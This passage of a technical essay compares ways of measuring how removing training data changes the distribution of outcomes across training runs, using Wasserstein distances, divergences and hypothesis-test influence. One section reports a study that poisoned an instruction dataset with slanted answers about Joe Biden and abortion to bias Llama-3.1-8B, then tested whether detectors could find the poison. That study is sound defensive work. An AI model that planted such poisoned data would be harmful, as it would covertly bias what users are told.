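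The order also affects how much a change in spread counts relative to a shift in location. *Ergodicity bounds in the Sliced Wasserstein distance for Schur stable autoregressive processes* (2025) lists as a basic property that a pure shift gives the same distance at every order, so $\mathcal{W}_1$ and $\mathcal{W}_2$ are both 0.5 for A. For normal curves with equal means, a difference of 1 in standard deviation gives a distance of 1 under $\mathcal{W}_2$ but only about 0.8 under $\mathcal{W}_1$. The four removals score 0.5, 0.802, 0.535 and 0.399 under $\mathcal{W}_1$, so A and D no longer tie. They tied under $\mathcal{W}_2$ only because it squares the movement.

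$\mathcal{W}_1$ has a simple relation to mean influence that $\mathcal{W}_2$ lacks. Match the sorted outcomes, and let $U$ be the average upward movement and $V$ the average downward movement, each counted over all runs. The mean changes by $U - V$, while $\mathcal{W}_1$ is $U + V$. Therefore

$$\mathcal{W}_1 = |U - V| + 2\min(U, V),$$

so the distance equals the size of the mean influence plus twice whichever movement is smaller. If removing an example moves every quantile the same way, as it does for A, the second part is zero and $\mathcal{W}_1$ is just the mean influence without its sign. For C and D, the upward and downward movements cancel exactly, and the mean misses everything.

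Sauerberg applies this formula to real populations. In 1849, life expectancy in Iceland was within 0.02 years of that in England and Wales, but the Wasserstein distance between their distributions of age at death was 6.20 years. More children died in Iceland, but Icelanders who reached middle age tended to live longer. Such cases were unusual. Across 69,188 comparisons between countries since 1990, the average gap in life expectancy was 3.57 years and the average Wasserstein distance was 3.69 years, so the difference in means usually accounted for nearly all of the distance. Removing training data might behave in the same way, with most examples pushing every run in one direction. Comparing $\mathcal{W}_1$ with the mean influence would show whether it does.

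### Changing the units

Converting measurements from megapascals to pounds per square inch multiplies them by about 145. Mean influence and both Wasserstein distances grow by the same factor, and variance-increase influence grows by its square, about 21,000. Under each measure, the ranking of training examples for one test input stays the same, because every example's value is multiplied by the same number.

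Influences are hard to compare or average over several test inputs because predictions vary more from run to run for some inputs than for others. A shift of 0.5 MPa is tiny if the predictions for a mix normally vary by 10 MPa, and very large if they vary by 0.1 MPa. Chen and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of a reference distribution to put several quantities on one diagram. For distributional influence, the natural reference is the distribution with all the data. But dividing makes trivial changes look huge when that standard deviation is close to zero, and it removes the original units, which a user may need to judge whether a change matters in practice.

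A nonlinear change of scale, such as converting a loss to a probability, can reverse a ranking of training examples by influence. For mean influence, this can happen because of averaging over runs. For the Wasserstein distance, it can happen even without randomness. Suppose a classifier has a loss of 1 on some photograph in every run, removing one training picture raises the loss to 2, and removing another lowers it to 0.1. The distances are 1 and 0.9, so the first picture has more influence. Converted to probabilities of the right label, the three losses become 0.37, 0.14 and 0.90. The distances are then 0.23 and 0.54, so the second picture has more influence. A signed ranking would avoid this reversal, because the first removal makes the prediction worse and the second makes it better on either scale.

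The size of a change also matters when the distribution without the example is only a prediction. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that some approximations used in influence functions predict changes that correlate well with the real ones but are wrong by a large factor. If the factor is the same for every example, the ranking by mean influence is unaffected, but the other two measures can be badly wrong. Suppose removing an example moves every run's error a fifth of the way towards zero, so that the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.8. The true variance-increase influence is −0.36 and the true Wasserstein influence is 0.2. A method that made every per-run shift ten times too large would flip the sign of each error and leave its size unchanged. The predicted distribution would be identical to the original, so both influences would be zero.

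### Measurements with several numbers

A measurement can also be a list of numbers, such as the predicted strengths of two mixes or the probabilities a classifier gives to ten labels. Mean influence then has one value for each number in the list. The variance becomes a table of variances and covariances, which a user must reduce to one number, for instance by adding up the variances. The Wasserstein distance is still a single number, but it is harder to compute. Lists have no natural order, so sorting no longer works, and a computer has to search for the matching with the smallest total distance.

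Measuring outcomes jointly can reveal changes that are missed when each outcome is measured separately. Suppose a network trained on all the data makes independent, normally distributed errors on two concrete mixes, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Removing an example leaves each error's distribution unchanged but raises the correlation between them to 0.9. A run that predicts too high for one mix now usually does the same for the other, which is a problem for a builder who relies on both predictions. Every measure of change is zero when applied to each mix separately, but the joint Wasserstein distance is 0.78, using the formula for normal distributions that Panaretos and Zemel give.

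The drawback is that the numbers in a list need a common scale. For example, a user who combines a predicted strength with a predicted setting time must decide how many minutes count as much as one megapascal. Sauerberg faced the same problem when comparing deaths by both age and cause, and says the penalty for moving a death from one cause to another "has no natural scale". The results changed noticeably with the penalty chosen. The problem mostly disappears when the quantities are of the same kind, like the strengths of two mixes.

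### Choosing a measure for a question

Mean influence is enough if the user wants to lower the measurement on average, and its sign shows whether to keep the example. Variance-increase influence directly addresses whether retraining will give the same answer. The Wasserstein distance suits an open-ended search for any example that changes the outcomes, and the location, scale and shape terms show what kind of change it makes.

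Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein distance for testing attribution methods because it can detect differences beyond the mean. This is a good argument for using it in a benchmark, where a method should predict the whole distribution, but a weaker one for using it to decide which data to delete, because the distance doesn't show whether deleting an example would raise or lower the outcome. They use mean influence in their own data-pruning experiment.

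A builder might care only about how often the network badly overestimates the strength of the concrete, not about its average error. The direct measure of a rare outcome like this is a tail probability, the chance that the measurement passes some limit.

| Removed | Chance of an error above 0.9 MPa | Chance of an error above 3 MPa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4% | 0.13% |
| A | 34.5% | 0.62% |
| B | 34.5% | 7.4% |
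| C | 50% | 0 |
| D | 3.6% | About one in a billion |

With the limit at 3 MPa, losing B makes a bad overestimate more than 50 times as likely. Losing C eliminates bad overestimates, even though C has the second-largest Wasserstein influence. With the limit at 0.9 MPa, losing C does the most damage, and A and B are equally important although B's Wasserstein influence is twice A's. The limit therefore has to be chosen based on the application, preferably before anyone looks at the results.

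A tail probability fits the general definition as it stands. Like Feldman and Zhang's measure, it is mean influence with a yes-or-no measurement, here whether the error passes the limit.

Sometimes the rare outcome is the one a developer wants. *Find Central Dogma Again* (2025) adapted a language model to match DNA with proteins, using many seeds. In one test, only 1 per cent of the results passed 70 per cent accuracy. Someone who trains 100 such models and keeps the best has a 63 per cent chance of getting one that good. If removing an example halved the share of good runs to 0.5 per cent, the chance would fall to 39 per cent. If a good run scores 20 points more than an ordinary one, the average accuracy would fall by only a tenth of a point.

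Common summaries of repeated training can miss changes like this. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty language-model training runs at several model sizes, reports results across seeds as a median and an interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the runs. Removing C increases the interquartile range from 1.35 to 2 MPa but leaves the variance unchanged. However, neither the median nor the interquartile range depends on how extreme the outer runs are, so a failure in one run out of a hundred would leave both almost unchanged. A tail probability would reflect such a failure if there were enough runs for it to appear. With 50 runs, there is a 61 per cent chance that it never does.

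## What do divergences and statistical tests measure instead?

Bayesian statisticians compared distributions with and without an observation long before anyone did this for neural networks. A Bayesian analysis produces a posterior, a probability distribution over a model's parameters that shows which values are plausible given the data. The more the posterior changes when an observation is removed, the more influential that observation is. *Bayesian analysis of outlier problems using divergence measures* (Peng and Dey, 1995) measures this change with divergences, which compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same values.

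Unlike a measurement distribution, a posterior describes parameters, and its spread comes from limited data. Repeating the analysis with a new seed therefore gives the same posterior, apart from small numerical errors. But the comparison has the same form as Definition 1, so a divergence can serve as the difference function $\Delta$.

### Ratios of probabilities

The most popular choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with densities $p$ and $q$, it is

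$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \int p(x) \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average of $\log(P(x)/Q(x))$ over outcomes $x$ drawn from $P$. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

Pratola, George and McCulloch (2023), in *Influential Observations in Bayesian Regression Tree Models*, put the posterior from all the data first and the posterior without the observation second. This order, KL(with‖without), has a practical advantage. Let $L$ be the probability that one sampled set of parameters gives to the observation. If the observations are independent, then

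$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{with} \,\|\, \text{without}) = \mathrm{mean}(\log L) + \log \mathrm{mean}(1/L),$$

where both means are over samples from the full posterior. A statistician can therefore fit the model once and score every observation without refitting. If all the samples give the observation the same probability, its influence is 0. If half of them give it 0.2 and half give it 0.4, its influence is 0.059.

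The shortcut works because removing an independent observation divides the posterior by $L$ and rescales it. Ordinary neural-network training has no such rule, although Bayesian influence functions, an attribution method, apply the same idea by treating weights near the trained ones as samples from a posterior.

KL belongs to a large family called the phi-divergences. Write $r$ for the probability of an outcome without the observation divided by its probability with it. Every phi-divergence is the average of $\varphi(r)$ over the outcomes with the observation, for some convex function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(1) = 0$. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2026) gives four examples. Setting $\varphi(r)$ to $-\log r$ gives KL(with‖without), $r \log r$ gives KL(without‖with), $1-\sqrt{r}$ gives the squared Hellinger distance, and $|r-1|/2$ gives the total variation distance,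 which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.

### A coin as a yardstick

A KL divergence has no units, so it is hard to tell whether 0.1 is a lot. Many Bayesian papers call an observation influential if its divergence exceeds 0.223. de Freitas and Azevedo (2024), in *Bayesian inference for scale mixtures of skew-normal linear models*, explain where the number comes from. The KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ is

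$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(4p(1-p)\right),$$

which is 0.223 for $p = 0.8$. An observation at the threshold therefore changes the posterior as much, in KL terms, as replacing a fair coin with one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. The choice of 80 per cent is a convention.

*A Bayesian Proportional Mean Model Using Panel Binary Data* (2025) lists thresholds for three other divergences: 0.416 for the J divergence (the sum of KL in both directions), 0.3 for total variation and 0.562 for the chi-square divergence. Calculating them shows that all three come from comparing a fair coin with one that lands heads 80% of the time.

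Danilevicz and Ehlers (2019), in *Bayesian influence diagnostics using normalizing functional Bregman divergence*, credit the coin comparison to McCulloch (1989) and doubt that anyone can justify extending it to every divergence and distribution. They instead divide each observation's divergence by the total for all observations, so the scores add up to 1. This makes it easy to see which observation stands out, but one will have the largest share even if none matters.

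The model also affects which observations pass the threshold. De Freitas and Azevedo predicted the lean body mass of 202 Australian athletes with five versions of a regression model that differed only in their assumed error distribution. Three versions had two influential athletes, and the other two versions had three.

For two normal curves with the same standard deviation, the KL divergence is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, so the 0.223 threshold corresponds to a shift of about 0.67 standard deviations. That may be a sensible limit for a study of 202 athletes, but hardly any single example in a large training set would reach it. In the experiment by Vary and colleagues, removing a typical photograph from CIFAR-10 appeared to shift the mean by about 1/200 of the standard deviation between seeds. That gives a KL divergence of 0.0000125, about 1/18,000 of the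 threshold.

### The order matters

The four hypothetical removals from the concrete data show how divergences differ from the earlier measures. Removing A shifts the bell curve of errors by 0.5, removing B doubles its width and shifts it slightly, removing C leaves only the values −1 and +1, and removing D halves the width.

| Removed | KL(with‖without) | KL(without‖with) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
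| A | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.197 |
| B | 0.319 | 0.812 | 0.323 |
| C | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |
| D | 0.807 | 0.318 | 0.323 |

D is more than twice as influential as B under KL(with‖without), and the reverse is true under KL(without‖with). The two disagree because KL is large when outcomes that are common under the first distribution are very rare under the second. An error of 2 MPa or more is fairly common with D in the data but almost never happens without it, so KL(with‖without) is large for D. Errors of 4 MPa are very rare with B in the data but occur in about one run in twenty without it, so KL(without‖with) is large for B.

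KL(without‖with) is therefore the right choice for a developer who worries that deleting data will cause new kinds of failure. The Bayesian convention, KL(with‖without), gives a high score to an example whose removal eliminates extreme outcomes. Total variation is the same in both directions and gives B and D nearly equal scores.

C's divergence is infinite because the distribution without C consists only of the values −1 and +1, and the smooth curve gives zero probability to any exact value. KL depends on the probability of each outcome but not on the distance between outcomes, so even rounding every prediction to the nearest hundredth of a megapascal makes KL(with‖without) infinite.

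The same problem arises with real training runs. Fifty losses from runs with an example and fifty from runs without it will rarely share a value if they are recorded to enough decimal places, so the KL divergence between the raw lists is infinite. To get a finite value, researchers must sort the losses into bins or fit smooth curves to them, and the result then depends on the bin width or the kind of curve. The Wasserstein distance can be computed directly from the raw losses.

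Divergences have an advantage when the scale of the measurement is arbitrary. Converting a loss to a probability can reverse a ranking by Wasserstein influence, but it leaves every phi-divergence unchanged because it relabels the outcomes without changing the ratio of each outcome's probabilities under the two distributions.

### When the change is small

The choice of divergence matters much less for small changes. Plummer shows this by giving each observation a weight $w$ and raising its likelihood to the power $w$. A weight of 1 leaves the observation as it is, 0 deletes it and 2 counts it twice.

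Suppose we change the weight of one observation from 1 to $1+\varepsilon$. Let $\ell$ be the log of the probability that a set of parameters gives to the observation, and $\bar{\ell}$ its average over the posterior. For small $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the new posterior to the old one is about $1 + \varepsilon(\ell - \bar{\ell})$. Now expand $\varphi(r)$ around $r = 1$. The constant term is zero by definition. The linear term averages to zero, because both posteriors have a total probability of 1. The squared term is the first one left, so

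$$D_\varphi \approx \frac{\varphi''(1)}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell).$$

Only the constant $\varphi''(1)$ depends on the divergence. It is 1 for KL in either direction and ¼ for the squared Hellinger distance. For small changes, these divergences therefore rank all observations in the same order, so the reversal between B and D can't happen. For instance, narrowing a bell curve by 1 per cent gives a KL divergence of about 0.0001 in both directions. Total variation, which Plummer leaves out, is an exception because $|r-1|$ has a corner at $r=1$ and so no second derivative there. It grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon^2$.

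The variance in the formula is an older measure of influence. Millar and Stewart derived it from the KL divergence in *Assessment of locally influential observations in Bayesian models* (2007). In *Local influence on posterior distributions under multiplicative modes of perturbation*, van der Linde found that it also essentially determines many other divergences. An observation scores highly if plausible sets of parameters assign it very different probabilities. Millar and Stewart also derived a version that compares predictions of future data instead of parameters, which is closer to comparing measurements.

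Because KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, an example that moves the average prediction twice as far as another scores four times as high. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes the gap between strong and weak examples look much wider than it does under mean influence or the Wasserstein distance.

Deleting an observation changes its weight by a full unit, which isn't always a small change. Plummer compares the local formula with deletion for linear regression, where the gap between them depends on the observation's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted line follows that observation. For an observation one noise standard deviation from the line, the two scores agree to within about 1 per cent when the leverage is 0.01. At a leverage of 0.5, the deletion score is nearly twice the local one, and as leverage approaches 1, the deletion score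 grows without limit while the local score stays finite. The approximation is therefore worst for high-leverage observations, which are the ones people most want to find.

Measurement distributions follow the same rule if they change smoothly as an example's weight changes. The argument for the rule doesn't carry over if a small change in weight makes some runs produce a completely different answer, as could happen with an example like C.

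### Guessing whether the data were there

Panda and colleagues base influence on a statistical test. A coin flip decides whether a model is trained on the full dataset or on the dataset without a group of examples $S$. Influence depends on how well someone who sees only the measurement can guess whether $S$ was in the data. If the best possible guess is no better than chance, $S$ had no influence on the measurement.

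A guess can be wrong in two ways. A type I error, or false alarm, is guessing that $S$ was missing when it was there. A type II error, or miss, is guessing that it was there when it was missing. A guesser who rarely says $S$ was missing makes few false alarms but many misses. The trade-off curve $f$ gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate. Panda and colleagues use this curve as their general definition of influence, which they call f-influence.

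For the four removals from the concrete data, the best guesser would detect the missing example this often:

| Removed | With 5% false alarms | With 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13% | 69% |
| B | 33% | 74% |
| C | 100% | 100% |
| D | 10% | 82% |

If an example had no influence, its detection rate would equal the false-alarm rate. C can always be detected from an error of exactly −1 or +1. B is easier to detect than D when false alarms must be rare, but harder when they are acceptable. Removing B produces extreme errors that rarely occur otherwise, so these errors are strong evidence that B was removed. Removing D produces errors close to zero, which are also common when D is in the data, so the guesser can detect most removals of D only by accepting many false alarms.

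The curve contains more information than any single divergence. Total variation is the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and the slope of the curve determines the KL divergence. But like the divergences, the curve doesn't show how far the outcomes move. If a network had no randomness and removing an example changed its prediction by a millionth of a megapascal, a guesser could detect the removal every time.

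These error rates differ from p-values. Panda and colleagues introduce their idea by asking whether deleting data has a "statistically significant" effect, but the significance of a difference depends on how many runs the researcher does. With 5 per cent false alarms, a guesser detects A's absence 13 per cent of the time from one run and more than 99.9 per cent of the time from the average of 100 runs, although A's influence is the same in both cases. The trade-off curve describes the two distributions themselves, so more runs make the estimate of the curve more precise without changing the curve.

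Panda and colleagues use the curve to explain why examples have no single ranking by influence when training is random. They consider two harmful examples. Deleting one always raises accuracy by 0.1 per cent, while deleting the other has a one-in-ten chance of raising it by 1 per cent. They draw trade-off curves that cross, so neither example is more influential at every false-alarm rate. Whether the curves cross depends on how much accuracy already varies between runs. With no other variation, the sure gain is always detectable and the occasional gain is detectable only a tenth of the time, so the curves don't cross. If accuracy normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the curves cross. With 1 per cent false alarms, a guesser detects the sure gain 2.3 per cent of the time and the occasional gain 9.3 per cent of the time. With 50 per cent false alarms, the guesser detects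 the sure gain 63 per cent of the time and the occasional gain 55 per cent of the time.

### The connection with privacy

The same guessing game is a standard test of whether a model leaks private data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a trained model to guess whether a certain person's record was in the training set. Differential privacy guarantees that this is hard. Dong, Roth and Su published a version of it in 2022 that expresses the guarantee as a trade-off curve, and Panda and colleagues take their definitions and most of their proofs from that version.

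A privacy guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset and record, while influence concerns only the dataset at hand and a particular group of examples. Influence can also be positive or negative, because an example can raise or lower a measurement, but privacy loss is never negative.

A privacy guarantee for a training program also limits the influence of every example on every measurement, because a measurement can't reveal more about the training data than the whole model does. If the guarantee makes a missing record at most as detectable as A, the influence of any single example is also at most as detectable as A.

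### Reducing the curve to one number

A whole curve is awkward to use as a score for each example, so Panda and colleagues replace it with a single number, the Gaussian influence $\mu$. It is the distance between two normal curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, that would be equally hard to tell apart. For a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$,

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

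where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. The formula is useful only if it gives the same answer at every false-alarm rate. It does for A, where $\mu$ is always 0.5. For B it gives 1.20 with 5 per cent false alarms and 0.63 with 50 per cent, and for D it gives 0.36 and 0.93. A single number can't describe the influence of either.

Panda and colleagues argue that such cases disappear in practice, because training consists of very many small updates. They prove that if an example has a Gaussian influence of $\mu$ on each of $k$ updates, its influence on the whole sequence is at most $\mu\sqrt{k}$. A hundred updates with an influence of 0.05 each would give at most 0.5. They also adapt a theorem from differential privacy that is similar to the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the combined trade-off curve of many small updates approaches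 a Gaussian one, whatever the shapes of the individual curves.

This theorem's combined curve describes a guesser who sees the result of every update. Someone who has only a measurement from the finished model knows much less, so the theorem limits how detectable the example can be but doesn't show that the measurement's own trade-off curve is Gaussian.

The other problem is with the conditions in the paper's appendix, which require the KL divergence of each update to become very small as the number of updates grows. Private training programs achieve this by adding random noise to every update, but ordinary training adds none. Given the weights before an update, the only uncertainty left, apart from any random changes to the images or the network, is which examples go into the batch. A batch that contains the example will generally produce weights that no other batch could produce, so KL(with‖without)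 for that update is infinite, for the same reason as in case C.

If the Gaussian limit holds anyway and the measurement has the same standard deviation with and without the example, $\mu$ is the shift in the mean divided by that standard deviation. Its sign is the opposite of mean influence, since $\mu$ is positive when the measurement is higher without the example. This would be a sensible score because it compares the example's effect with the ordinary variation between runs. But it uses only the means and one standard deviation, so it wouldn't detect a change in the spread or shape of the outcomes.

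### Estimating influence from one run

Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of runs with and without the data. The f-INE algorithm avoids this by collecting many values from a single training run.

The model always trains on the full dataset. After each pass through the data, the program calculates the gradient for the test example, which is the direction to move the weights to change the loss on that example. It then draws a random batch of training examples, adds $S$ to it, and calculates how well the batch's gradients line up with the test gradient. This gradient similarity estimates how much an update on that batch would reduce the test loss. The program does the same for another random batch that doesn't contain $S$. After 100 passes, it has 100 similarities with $S$ and 100 without it.

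Similarities from the same run tend to follow a common trend as training proceeds. To remove this trend, the program trains an auxiliary model from a different random start and subtracts that model's similarities, so the "single" run involves training two models. The program then tries many thresholds, calculates $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\mu$ for each, and keeps the $\mu$ furthest from zero.

This differs from the quantity in the definition in two ways. The definition compares models trained with $S$ to models trained without it, but the algorithm never trains a model without $S$. The definition also concerns the spread between runs with different seeds, while the spread in the algorithm's lists comes from different moments in training and different batches.

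Keeping the most extreme $\mu$ can also be misleading if the Gaussian assumption is wrong. If the assumption were right, every threshold would give the same $\mu$ apart from noise, and an average would do. But suppose two lists differ like the outcomes with and without D, with the same mean but half the spread. At a threshold $t$, the formula gives $\mu = -t$, so the score grows in size as the threshold moves outward, limited only by the number of values in the lists. With 100 values in each list, it can reach about 1.2 in size before the narrower list has no values beyond the threshold, compared with 0.5 for A. Its sign is also arbitrary, because a threshold equally far out on the other side gives the same number with the opposite sign.

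A single value can change the result a lot at such thresholds. If one value out of 100 in the list without $S$ is above the threshold, the second term of the formula is 2.33, and if two are, it is 2.05. If none are, it is infinite, so a program has to cap the result or skip the threshold.

The subtraction may also make the two lists differ for reasons unrelated to $S$. The published algorithm subtracts the auxiliary model's similarity for the batch containing $S$ from both lists. In the list with $S$, both models use the same batch, so if that batch suits the test example, the effect partly cancels. In the list without $S$, the models use different batches, so the effect doesn't cancel, and the list will probably be more spread out even if $S$ has no influence.

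### Finding bad data

Panda and colleagues tested the algorithm on deliberately corrupted data. In the first experiment, they gave wrong labels to 20 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, and ranked each training image by its influence on its own loss. A mislabelled image should rank high, because the model can hardly predict its wrong label without training on that image.

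At finding mislabelled digits, the f-INE algorithm outperformed TRAK by 13.85 per cent on average and influence functions by 3.83 per cent, but it outperformed TracIn by only 0.05 per cent. TracIn is an older attribution method that adds up gradient similarities over the course of training. The two methods also did about equally well on mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs, averaged over three runs. Both use the same kind of gradient similarities, so these experiments give little reason to think that comparing whole distributions helped.

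The language-model experiment produced a clearer difference. Panda and colleagues took LIMA, a collection of instructions with example answers, and added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden and 50 with negative answers about abortion. They trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B on the expanded collection, then asked it ten multiple-choice questions on each topic. It gave 40 per cent more negative answers about Biden and 60 per cent more about abortion than a model trained on the clean collection.

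They then ranked all the training instructions by their influence on those answers. They compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages gradient similarities. For Biden, the top 20 per cent of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60 per cent of the 50 poisoned instructions, compared with 44 per cent for LESS and about 20 per cent expected from a random ranking. These figures are averages over three training runs. f-INE was also ahead for abortion. This is decent evidence that f-INE is better at finding this kind of poison, though it comes from one model and two topics.

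Scores from f-INE also varied less between the three runs. Panda and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each instruction's score by the size of its mean, and the average result was 64 per cent lower for f-INE than for LESS. Part of this gap may come from dividing by the mean, which gives a very large result when the mean is close to zero. A mean close to zero is much more likely for LESS, which averages positive and negative similarities, than for f-INE, which keeps the value furthest from zero.

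### The heavy tail

To explain f-INE's advantage over LESS, Panda and colleagues examine one poisoned instruction, which asks for a short story about Biden's childhood. The answer is mostly warm, with a few cynical remarks. The instruction scored 2.64 on f-INE and 0.04 on LESS. The f-INE score is a distance in standard deviations and the LESS score is an average similarity that can't exceed 1, so only their ranks are comparable. The instruction was in the top 10 per cent by f-INE but not among the most influential by LESS.

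LESS missed the instruction because the averages of the two lists were close. Panda and colleagues say f-INE found it because one list had a heavy tail of high similarities where the other had no values. But their argument for using $\mu$ requires influence to be Gaussian, and in that case a heavy tail would add nothing to the shift in the mean. If the tail made the difference, the two lists don't fit the Gaussian model, and 2.64 describes the curve at one favourable threshold rather than as a whole.

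The tail was also in the list without the instruction. The similarities in that list come from random batches of other training data, so the instruction can't have produced them directly. The other list adds the instruction to random batches from the same data, and one more example in a batch of 64 changes the average only slightly. A tail that appears in only one list could therefore be due to which batches the program happened to draw.

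The algorithm may still be a good detector of poisoned data even if its scores don't estimate distributional influence. The experiments don't show whether they do, because none compares the scores with the $\mu$ obtained by training many models with the data and many without it.

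## Do the measures single out different examples in real training?

The four hypothetical removals from the concrete data were chosen to make the measures disagree. Mlodozeniec and colleagues looked for the same disagreement in networks they trained. They found individual cases, but when they ranked random groups of examples, Wasserstein influence gave mostly the same order as mean influence.

### One point on a curve

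In the simplest experiment, a network learns a curve from a synthetic dataset that pairs one input number with one output number. The experiment measures the network's output at a single test input. The training point $x_{30}$ has the largest mean influence, while $x_{31}$ has the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing $x_{31}$ moves the average output only modestly but makes the outputs vary far more from run to run.

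The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the change in the mean, so $x_{31}$'s distance must be larger than $x_{30}$'s mean shift. Suppose that removing $x_{30}$ shifts the mean by 1 and removing $x_{31}$ shifts it by 0.5. The squared distance for $x_{31}$ is then more than 1, and its mean shift contributes only 0.25, so at least three quarters of the squared distance must come from a change in spread or shape.

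This is probably because $x_{31}$ constrains the curve near the test input. Without it, some runs predict too high there and others too low, so the average hardly changes.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a case, but not how common it is. The dataset is synthetic, and a researcher can arrange the points to make the effect easy to see. The paper also doesn't say how many runs this comparison used.

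### Handwritten digits

The second experiment trains a network with three hidden layers on real data, the MNIST digits. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to predict how removing training images would change the distribution of a measurement. They looked for images whose removal would change the variance a lot and the mean only a little. The images they found for lowering the variance differed from those for shifting the mean, so ranking the training set by mean influence alone would not have identified the images that affect the variance. When they retrained without the chosen images, the measurement changed as predicted.

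The retraining makes this better evidence than a ranking alone. When researchers score thousands of images with a noisy method, some reach the top by chance, and their scores overstate their effects. Those chance errors don't carry over to new training runs. But the paper again doesn't say how many runs it used. The result also concerns variance rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show that deleting the images would produce a better classifier.

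### Twenty random removals

Both experiments pick out striking examples. To compare whole rankings, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training data, trained 50 models on the rest, and repeated this for 20 different random tenths. They also trained 50 models on all the data, for a total of 1,050 runs each for the concrete network and the digit network.

For each test input, they ranked the 20 removals by the size of the mean influence, by Wasserstein influence and by variance influence. They compared the rankings in two ways and averaged the results over test inputs. The footrule distance adds up how many places each removal moves between two rankings. It is 0 for identical rankings and 200 for reversed ones. The other is the share of the top 10 per cent, here two removals, that two rankings have in common.

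Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated rankings would give. Diaconis and Graham showed that the average footrule distance between two random rankings of $n$ items is $(n^2-1)/3$, or 133 for 20 items. *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs (Ph.D. thesis)* reproduces this result. Two unrelated rankings would share 10 per cent of their top two on average, because each item in one top two has a 2-in-20 chance of being in the other.

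The agreement column below rescales the footrule distance so that 0 per cent is the average expected by chance and 100 per cent means identical rankings.

| Rankings compared | Network | Footrule distance | Agreement | Overlap of top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and Wasserstein | Concrete | 27.4 | 79% | 47% |
| Mean and Wasserstein | Digits | 32.2 | 76% | 54% |
| Mean and variance | Concrete | 129.7 | 2% | 8% |
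| Mean and variance | Digits | 106.3 | 20% | 11% |
| Unrelated rankings | – | 133 | 0% | 10% |

Switching from the mean to the Wasserstein distance moves a removal by only about one and a half places in the ranking on average. The two rankings typically share one of their top two removals, so the choice of measure can change which removal comes first. But in these two settings, the Wasserstein ranking adds fairly little information to the mean ranking.

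The variance ranking, by contrast, is about as far from the mean ranking as a random ranking would be for the concrete network. For the digits it is somewhat closer, at a distance of 106.3 compared with an average of 133 for unrelated rankings. The distance between two unrelated rankings would often differ from that average by about 19, so 106.3 would be unremarkable for one test input. An average over many inputs should vary less, but it is hard to say how much less because all the inputs share the same trained models.

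Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that both alternatives to the mean give "meaningfully different rankings". The table supports this much better for variance than for the Wasserstein distance.

### Signs and noise in the rankings

Part of the gap between mean and variance could come from how the paper treats signs. The comparison ignores the direction of the mean shift but apparently keeps the direction of the variance change. If so, an example whose removal greatly lowers the variance would rank last despite its large effect.

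This could hide a close relationship. If removals with larger mean shifts always had larger variance changes, and each variance change was equally likely to be up or down, the expected footrule distance would be about 131, almost the same as for unrelated rankings. But the top two would overlap by 50 per cent, whereas the actual overlaps are 8 and 11 per cent. So the signs can't explain the whole result unless large mean shifts usually come with a fall in variance.

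Noise is a more serious problem. A variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20 per cent if the measurements follow a bell curve. Suppose the true variances after the 20 removals differed by a standard deviation of 10 per cent. If the experiment were repeated with new seeds, the old and new variance estimates would have a correlation of only about 0.2. A variance ranking that changes this much between repeats could hardly match the mean ranking. Vary and colleagues describe the same weakening of correlations when researchers estimate means from too few runs, and trace the standard correction to Spearman in 1904.

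For the Wasserstein distance, by contrast, noise would make the two rankings tend to agree even if none of the removals had any effect. The paper calculates the mean and the distance from the same 50 runs, so if the runs without one particular tenth happen to come out high, both measures go up. For two sets of 50 values drawn from the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance difference between their means adds 0.04 to the squared Wasserstein distance on average, and the chance difference between their standard deviations adds about 0.02.

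For a bell curve, errors in the mean and the variance are independent, so calculating both from the same runs doesn't make their rankings agree more. Noise therefore pulls the Wasserstein ranking towards the mean ranking and pushes the variance ranking towards chance, which is the pattern in the table. How much of the pattern is noise depends on the size of the real effects, which the table doesn't give. One check would be to calculate the mean from half of the runs and the Wasserstein distance or variance from the other half. Another would be to compare variance rankings from the two halves.

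The table also describes groups rather than single examples. In the concrete data, a group is a tenth of the dataset, or about a hundred mixes, most of them presumably ordinary. If one mix acted like $x_{31}$, its effect would be combined with those of the rest of its group. So the rankings by mean and Wasserstein influence could be close for random groups and still differ for the few unusual examples that people most want to find.

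### Image generators

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tried the measures on a latent diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. They trained five copies with different seeds on ArtBench, a collection of artworks. They measured the model's loss on a generated picture, a rough guide to how likely the model is to produce it.

The paper uses influence functions to predict the effect of each training image, and ranks the images by Wasserstein influence, by mean influence and by predicted effect on a single model. The most and least influential images differed between the rankings. However, the rankings are all predictions, and the paper reports no retraining without the selected images. The result therefore shows that the choice of measure changes which images the method selects, but not that the images really have different kinds of effect.

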